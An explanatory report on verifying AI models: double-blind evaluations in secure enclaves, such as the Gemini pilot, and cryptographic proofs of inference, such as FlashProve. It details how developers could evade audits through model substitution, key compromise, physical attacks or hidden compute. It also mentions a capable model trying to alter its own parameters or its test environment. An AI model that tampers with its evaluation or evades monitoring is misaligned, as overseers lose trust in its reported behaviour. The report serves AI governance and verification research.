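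On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its Gemini models this way. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the usual problem to a student seeing the exam questions beforehand. This seems common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites a study that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Questions can slip into training data by accident even when a developer has promised not to keep them.

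The tester could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over its most valuable property. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider an unprotected copy of a frontier model just to keep a benchmark secret.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private key from them, and the chip maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secrets leak, or if the chip maker mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

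Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a separate key for it and uses that key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key never leaves the hardware and disappears when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory or removed the disk should find only scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the data out. If the enclave ran a remote login service, for example, an administrator could log in and change the code. The enclave therefore needs an operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and each party needs to know that the enclave is running that system.

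To show this, the enclave measures its software by hashing each layer as it loads. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and each layer does the same for the next, up to the application that runs the test. The processor puts these hashes in a report and signs it.

Each party requests its own report before it releases any data. As with signed telemetry, the request includes a new random number so that an old report can't be reused. The party checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares every hash with the one it expected. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The party uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so its data can reach only the enclave that passed the check.

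A hash can show that software has not changed, but not what the software does. Suppose the report gives 8e41 for the operating system. The tester has read the published source code and found nothing in it that could leak the questions, but it still has to confirm that this code compiles to a file with that hash. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and hash. The tester can compile the code itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. If the operator had substituted another system, a single person who rebuilt the code could expose the substitution by publishing the mismatch.

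The chip maker keeps the processor's lowest-level code secret, so nobody else can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable and point out that the parties already rely on the chip maker's signature.

Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that hashes can also leave out settings that change what a program does without changing the program itself. The report can then look correct while the software breaks the rules. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design.

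A hash taken at launch also doesn't show what happens later. This casts doubt on one of the more ambitious ideas in *Double Blind Evals*, that an enclave would halt immediately if a very capable model tried to alter its own parameters or its test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. That would require something to keep measuring the software while it ran.

### Keeping the code secret too

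Two people can use an enclave without trusting each other if they agree on the program. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, shows who has more, and deletes everything. Each checks the enclave's report and then sends in their balance.

An AI test is harder to arrange because the code may be secret as well. The software that runs a model can reveal the model's design, and a tester may want to hide how it grades the answers. But all such code is built from small operations that are not themselves secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party hide parts of its code. A program in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

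This protects the tester's questions, but it doesn't show which model the hidden code runs, because a developer could build a different model from the same permitted operations.

### The pilot

The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. Intel's enclave technology protected the host computer's memory. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

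Two organisations tested the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered hazards such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime, self-harm and hate speech. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

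The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares its prompts and grading code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions to develop against.
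5. Each party uploads its real code and data, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever parties they agreed on.

AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted Gemini's answers and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither tester could see the model's parameters.

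*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores and does not state how many prompts the testers used. It is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not of how safe Gemini is.

An earlier trial had much less at stake than the Gemini pilot, in which both sides put something they wanted to protect into the enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the method in 2024 with GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Nothing in the trial was secret, so a leak would have harmed nobody. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

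The pilot was still small compared with a test of a frontier model. By the time of the announcement, Google had released two newer Flash-Lite models, 3.1 and 3.5 (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*). The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such GPUs, even at one byte per parameter, and the enclave would have to extend across all of them, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step. The 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal proprietary information about the model, so extending the enclave would also add ways for information to leak.

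### Google's part in the test

An enclave is supposed to protect data from the company that runs the machine. In the pilot, that company was Google, which also developed the model and owned both the cloud and part of the system that checked the enclave.

| What the design calls for | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The tester can read the developer's code, or confirm that hidden parts can't send data out | Google's software relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody could check all of it |
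| Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hashes | The operating system's code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses a private signing key, so others can't reproduce it |
| Each party verifies the chip's report independently | The parties relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report |

Trask and colleagues disclose all three limitations and write that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. But each limitation makes the tester rely more on Google, and the enclave was meant to prevent Google from accessing the questions.

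The guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding. A developer that rents an enclave from an unrelated cloud company would need help from both that company and the chip maker to see the questions. In the pilot, Google would have needed only a chip maker's help. It may not have needed even that, because a company that verifies its own machine's report could in principle approve a false one.

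There is no sign that Google did this, and it had little to gain. Seeing the prompts might have slightly improved a future score on one benchmark, while getting caught would have damaged a cloud business that sells the same protection to customers. Google would be much more tempted if a test decided whether it could release its best model.

The two organisations that ran the tests are independent of Google, but the technical report is less independent. Half of its 30 authors work at Google, and Trask is listed under both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined also lists Google as an early funder of PySyft.

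The most obvious improvement would be to run the test on a cloud that Google doesn't own. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, which neither Anthropic nor the UK's institute owned, although Microsoft helped verify the enclave. Google would then have to trust an enclave to protect its model from a competitor. If Google refused, testers could reasonably wonder whether the same technology adequately protects their questions from Google.

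### Whether customers get the same model

The pilot doesn't show that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. The testers couldn't see the parameters, and customers have no hash to compare with the one in the enclave. A developer could pass the test with a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells.

Even an honest developer may run the model differently in an enclave than it does for customers. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, Google trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs. The pilot used an Nvidia chip. If customers' requests also run on TPUs, rounding could make the answers differ slightly from those in the test. The safety filters around a model can also differ, and these would probably have a larger effect on answers to dangerous prompts.

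*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves to link a test score to the model that answers customers. The developer and the auditor each load their encrypted files into an enclave. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

Customers then send their requests to another enclave, which downloads the statement from the log before it accepts a model. Suppose the log shows that the model with hash 5c70 scored 94% on a test. If the provider tries to load a version with one changed parameter, its hash will differ and the enclave will stop. If the hash matches, the enclave answers the customer's prompt and signs a statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could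 use this signed statement to prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it.

The log could also discourage the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, because a developer that put 27 variants through the audit would leave 27 entries. The log would not record tests the developer ran beforehand on its own machines.

Models too large for the enclave are a problem for this scheme. Schnabl and colleagues let the developer compress the model inside an enclave, which then certifies that the small version came from the large one. The developer can have the small version audited and serve the large one, but the certificate doesn't show that the two behave alike. In their experiment, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.4% of questions on the MMLU exam correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, though the two also had different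 limits on input length. A gap of that size could change whether a model passes a safety test.

A frequently updated model would need frequent audits, since any change to the parameters changes the hash. The provider would also have to answer every customer from an enclave. This now seems plausible, because Google Cloud already uses Intel's and Nvidia's enclave technology to run Private Cloud Compute, Apple's AI service. Apple's purpose is to keep users' data private, but users could check the same kind of signed report to see which model is answering.

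Even then, the report would describe only one enclave. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second one on the same machine, with a different model and no monitoring, and the first could not detect it. Undeclared work on 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, at 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, would total 10²⁴ operations in about four months. An enclave can therefore support a statement about a particular answer, but a verifier would still need something like power meters or network taps to account for all of an operator's computing.

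### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's cloud, using enclaves that worked only with ordinary processors (CPUs). They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, with these results:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| CPU without an enclave, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
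| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

By their own figures, the prototype cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. They put it at 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost of using a CPU because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU.

The prototype's slowness is a bigger problem than its price. An audit with 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $29 but take about three days. The GPU would finish the same audit in 41 minutes for about 60 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the price of ordinary GPU inference.

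Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5% for the Gemini pilot. They took this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip, and did not measure it themselves. The 2024 trial's organisers cite the same article, so neither estimate comes from measuring an audit of a large model on a GPU.

The difference between a 5% increase in cost and a fivefold one hardly matters for a single audit, since the GPU time in the example would cost about $3 even at the higher figure. It matters a great deal if every customer's request has to pass through an enclave. At Nvidia's figure, a company that spends $1 billion a year on inference would pay up to $50 million more, which developers might accept as a cost of regulation. At five times the cost, it would pay $4 billion more, which they would surely fight.

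For now, people's time seems to be the main resource an audit uses. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than computing does. Checking the software around an enclave also takes skilled work. When the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google service that runs AI for phone apps in a protected cloud, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. The review did not cover the underlying enclave platform. Much of this work would not need repeating in later audits if the software stayed the same, so the first audit of a system should take the most work.

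### When the operator owns the building

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current enclaves. In its reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel reaffirmed that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

This is a reasonable position for most of Intel's customers. A hospital that rents a server mainly needs protection from hackers, other customers and remote administrators. The cloud company guards its data centre and would lose business if its staff attacked the hospital's server.

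By contrast, an AI developer that runs an audit in its own data centre decides who enters the building, can work on a server for months without interruption, and has a direct interest in the result. If it read the enclave's memory, it could learn the test questions. If it obtained a key that signs the reports, it could forge a report for software that never ran, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a genuine one.

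The weakness matters more as the stakes rise. Gloria Z considers some physical attacks relatively easy for a state that wants to cheat on a treaty. A state might also pressure a chip maker, and anyone who controlled the maker's certification keys could produce valid reports without touching a chip. The cost of an attack and the risk that an employee would report it may be enough to deter a company facing a domestic regulator, at least for routine tests.

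Testers can avoid much of the problem by choosing where the enclave runs. A test needs only a few machines for a short time, so the parties could rent them from a cloud company that has no stake in the result. Alternatively, the developer could send the model to the tester. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government programme that began in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on hidden data in an isolated environment. This keeps the questions from the developer, but the developer has to trust the government with its model.

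Moving the machines is much less practical for the part of Schnabl and colleagues' scheme that serves customers, because a large developer can't move its entire service into someone else's building. A verifier could instead post guards, install cameras and seal the servers, as Cankaya proposes for network taps, but the enclave's report would then be only as reliable as those protections.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several chip makers. If a regulator required all the results to agree, a developer would have to defeat every enclave to fake a score. But each enclave would hold a copy of the questions and the model, so someone who defeated any one could steal both. Using several enclaves could suit a regulator that needs a reliable result and can write new questions for the next audit. MLCommons, which wants to keep its reserve prompts secret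 for future tests, would probably be better off with a single enclave.

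## FlashProve: a cryptographic proof of which model answered

A verifier checks the mathematics of a cryptographic proof on its own computer, so the proof, unlike an enclave's signed report, doesn't depend on the chip maker's keys or on who can get into the building. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving that a particular answer came from a particular model. The proof keeps the model's weights (its parameters) secret, so a company that sells a closed model could use it too.

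Two months earlier, *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product. It said the overhead was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. FlashProve reduces the overhead enough for spot checks, but probably not for proving every answer.

### From the weights to the proof

FlashProve works in four steps:

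1. **Commitment.** The provider computes a fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it.
2. **Answer.** A customer sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer.
3. **Proof.** The provider's GPU later processes the prompt and the answer together and produces a proof that the committed weights give that answer.
4. **Check.** The customer's computer compares the prompt, the answer, the fingerprint and the proof, and accepts or rejects them. It needs no GPU and never receives the weights.

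A provider that advertises a large model but answers from a cheaper one cannot produce a valid proof linking the cheaper model's text to the large model's fingerprint, unless both models would have written the same text. If the provider commits to the cheaper model instead, the fingerprint it publishes won't match the large model's. A quantized copy of the large model also has a different fingerprint, whereas the statistical tests that auditors run through an API often miss such copies.

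FlashProve's proof is a zkSNARK, a "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026). "Non-interactive" means the provider sends a single file and answers no further questions. Cryptographers say "argument" because someone with unlimited computing power could fake a proof.

A short proof can cover a long computation because proof systems of this kind spread every error across many positions. Suppose the provider must show that it added the lists (1, 2) and (2, 3) correctly. It treats each list as the start of a straight line and extends it to 100 positions, so the first continues as 3, 4, 5 and the second as 4, 5, 6. The correct sum, (3, 5), continues as 7, 9, 11. At position 40, the two lines have the values 40 and 41, and the sum has the value 81. If the provider falsely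 claimed that the sum was (3, 6), its line would have the value 120 there. The false line matches the correct one only at position 1, so a check at a random position has a 99% chance of exposing the error.

The provider must fix all these values before it knows which positions the verifier will check. It therefore commits to them with hashes, and a further hash of those commitments selects the positions. A dishonest provider could keep changing the values to try to get positions where it would pass the check more easily, so the system checks enough positions to make this infeasible.

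The guarantee thus depends on the hash function being secure and the verifier's software being correct. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects the method to withstand quantum computers as well.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The prover ran on one H100 with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Razzaq and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give these results:

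| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

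The proof is thousands of times larger than the text it covers, but only about a ten-thousandth the size of the model. Checking it on a single thread takes barely longer than on 24, so an ordinary laptop should be able to check it.

Earlier systems were much slower. *zkComposer* (2026) measured one called zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens took 94.55 milliseconds and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve would take about a minute for a single 1,000-token request, or 9 seconds per request in a batch.

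Some of the improvement comes from doing less work, because the prover's effort depends on the 17 billion parameters in use, not on all 400 billion. FlashProve also loads the weights onto the GPU in pieces, so one chip is enough. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes newer systems that prove a whole generated sequence at once, whereas zkGPT and similar systems prove a single pass through the model and have to repeat the proof for every token.

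These systems can only be compared roughly. The start-up Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but outsiders could not re-run the benchmark as of 12 August, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, so others can test its figures.

FlashProve's tightest limit is length, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words. A customer who asked for a summary of a long contract couldn't get a proof of the answer, nor could a programmer whose AI agent had read thousands of lines of code. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності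 моделей штучного інтелекту*.

### Proving 1% of the answers

Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so a company that serves customers with 10,000 GPUs would need another 7,000 to 9,500 to prove 1% of its answers. Proving one answer in 10,000 would take only 70 to 95 more GPUs.

An auditor usually needs proofs for far fewer than 1% of answers. In Cankaya's audits of tapped traffic, 3,000 random checks were enough. At FlashProve's batch speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours. The auditor would download 56 gigabytes of proofs and check them in about 17.5 hours on a single processor thread. If only proved answers count toward the limit of 16 million, one commitment would last more than 5,000 such audits.

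FlashProve needs much less compute than Cankaya assumed such proofs would. Two H100s running it could prove about 18,000 requests a day, as long as each request stayed within the length limit. Cankaya expected fewer from 100 GPUs with a far smaller model.

FlashProve proves requests in batches after the provider has answered them, so the design seems to let the auditor wait until then to choose the sample. If the provider knew the sample in advance, it could use the advertised model only for those requests. Someone other than the provider must hold a record of the answers, such as the customers' own copies or hashes from a network tap. A missing proof must also count against the provider. Otherwise, the provider could decline to prove the answers it had faked.

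### The dispute over the baseline

The overhead depends on what counts as ordinary inference. Constantin describes the baseline as running the model normally. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which proposes a rival system, gives the overhead as 71 to 93 times the *prefill* time, the time a model needs to process text it already has. Prefill takes less GPU time per token than generating new text.

The arithmetic supports Song's reading. If proving 111 tokens per second is 72 times slower than the baseline, each baseline GPU handled about 8,000 tokens per second, four times the 2,000 that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for a GPU generating answers. Proving would be only about 18 times slower than their figure, and proving 1% of answers would take 1,800 extra GPUs instead of 7,000 or more. This is only an illustration, since the hardware and models differ, but the usual figure may well overstate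 the overhead for a provider that spends most of its GPU time generating text.

Anthropic's comparison also used two different versions of Maverick. FlashProve proved the 4-bit version on one GPU, while the baseline ran an 8-bit floating-point version on eight GPUs. The ratio is probably higher at heavy load because the baseline is more efficient when a busy server makes better use of its chips.

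FlashProve proves 17.41 tokens per second, so a 1,024-token request takes 58.8 seconds. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 58.8 seconds as the time to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt, which makes FlashProve look far slower than it is. The figure evidently covers the entire sequence, so proving a 500-token answer would not take 500 times as long.

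Merbaum and colleagues' own system, which shares its name with Meta's model, is much faster but works only when the weights are public. The server does the large multiplications, and the user's computer checks them and does the remaining steps. A laptop received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the same 400-billion-parameter model, with almost no extra work for the server.

### The proved model and the served model

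Song's more serious objection is that FlashProve, like the older proofs of training, proves an integer version of the model, while providers normally serve a floating-point one. The two versions can produce different words when an answer is long or when candidate words are nearly tied. An honest provider then could not prove its own answer, so an auditor could not treat a missing proof as clear evidence of cheating. Song adds that whether a proof is possible depends on hidden values inside the model, so repeated failures could leak information about it.

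*Sable* (2026), another recent proof system, requires the server to run exactly the integer function it proves. This would remove the mismatch, but providers would have to change how they serve customers. The loss of quality might be small. When Merbaum and colleagues converted the weights and the inputs to the large multiplications into integers, Llama 4's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed by only 0.2%.

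Song's FlashProve-Next instead leaves the provider's software almost unchanged and checks random pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding in each. The guarantee is weaker because, by default, the system can accept an answer even if just under half of the computation was wrong. Lowering that share to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time. For now, FlashProve-Next's proof covers the model the provider is serving, whereas FlashProve's stricter proof may cover a different one.

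### What the Lean proofs add

A flaw in a proof system can let false statements through, as Chaliasos and Pham showed when they found one in the OpenVM library. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Sable's designers warn of a particularly subtle flaw in which a calculation that is correct only after wrapping hides a changed computation.

Anthropic had another reason to worry because its own model, Claude, helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove three properties of the protocol. An honest provider can produce a proof that passes (completeness), a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted (soundness), and the proof does not reveal the weights (zero knowledge).

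The release includes two programs for checking proofs, as Pogorelec explains. One, written in Lean, is slow, but Lean guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is faster and meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but they might still disagree on a proof designed to exploit the C++ program. An auditor could run the Lean version for important results.

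Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code by hand. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to decide whether it is the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean in mathematics, similarly says that AI-written Lean code can carry an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests before relying on it.

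The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it could leak information about the weights or prevent an honest provider from producing a proof, but it should not let a false answer pass, because the verifier would reject that answer.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed weights give a particular answer to a particular prompt. It does not show that the model is safe, that the answer is correct, or how the provider trained the weights. Showing how the provider trained them would require a proof of training, which would take much more computation.

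A fingerprint also doesn't show by itself that anyone tested the model. An evaluator could link the model it tested to the one customers use by asking for proofs during its tests and checking that customers later receive proofs with the same fingerprint. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining proofs of a model's answers to a whole test into a certificate of its score. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover hidden instructions, so Song's design also commits the provider to those instructions and to the rule for choosing each token.

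The proof also doesn't identify the machine that did the work and, like an enclave's report, doesn't account for the operator's other computing. This limits one use Anthropic suggests, which is letting regulators confirm that a company's hardware is serving approved models and isn't being used to break a pacing agreement.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), published four months before FlashProve, found a further problem with that use. A model can pass some proofs of inference while doing very little real computation. Customers would probably notice if such a model gave poor answers, but a regulator that only counted valid proofs might credit the company with far more inference than its chips had done. The company could then use the spare chip time for work it had not declared.
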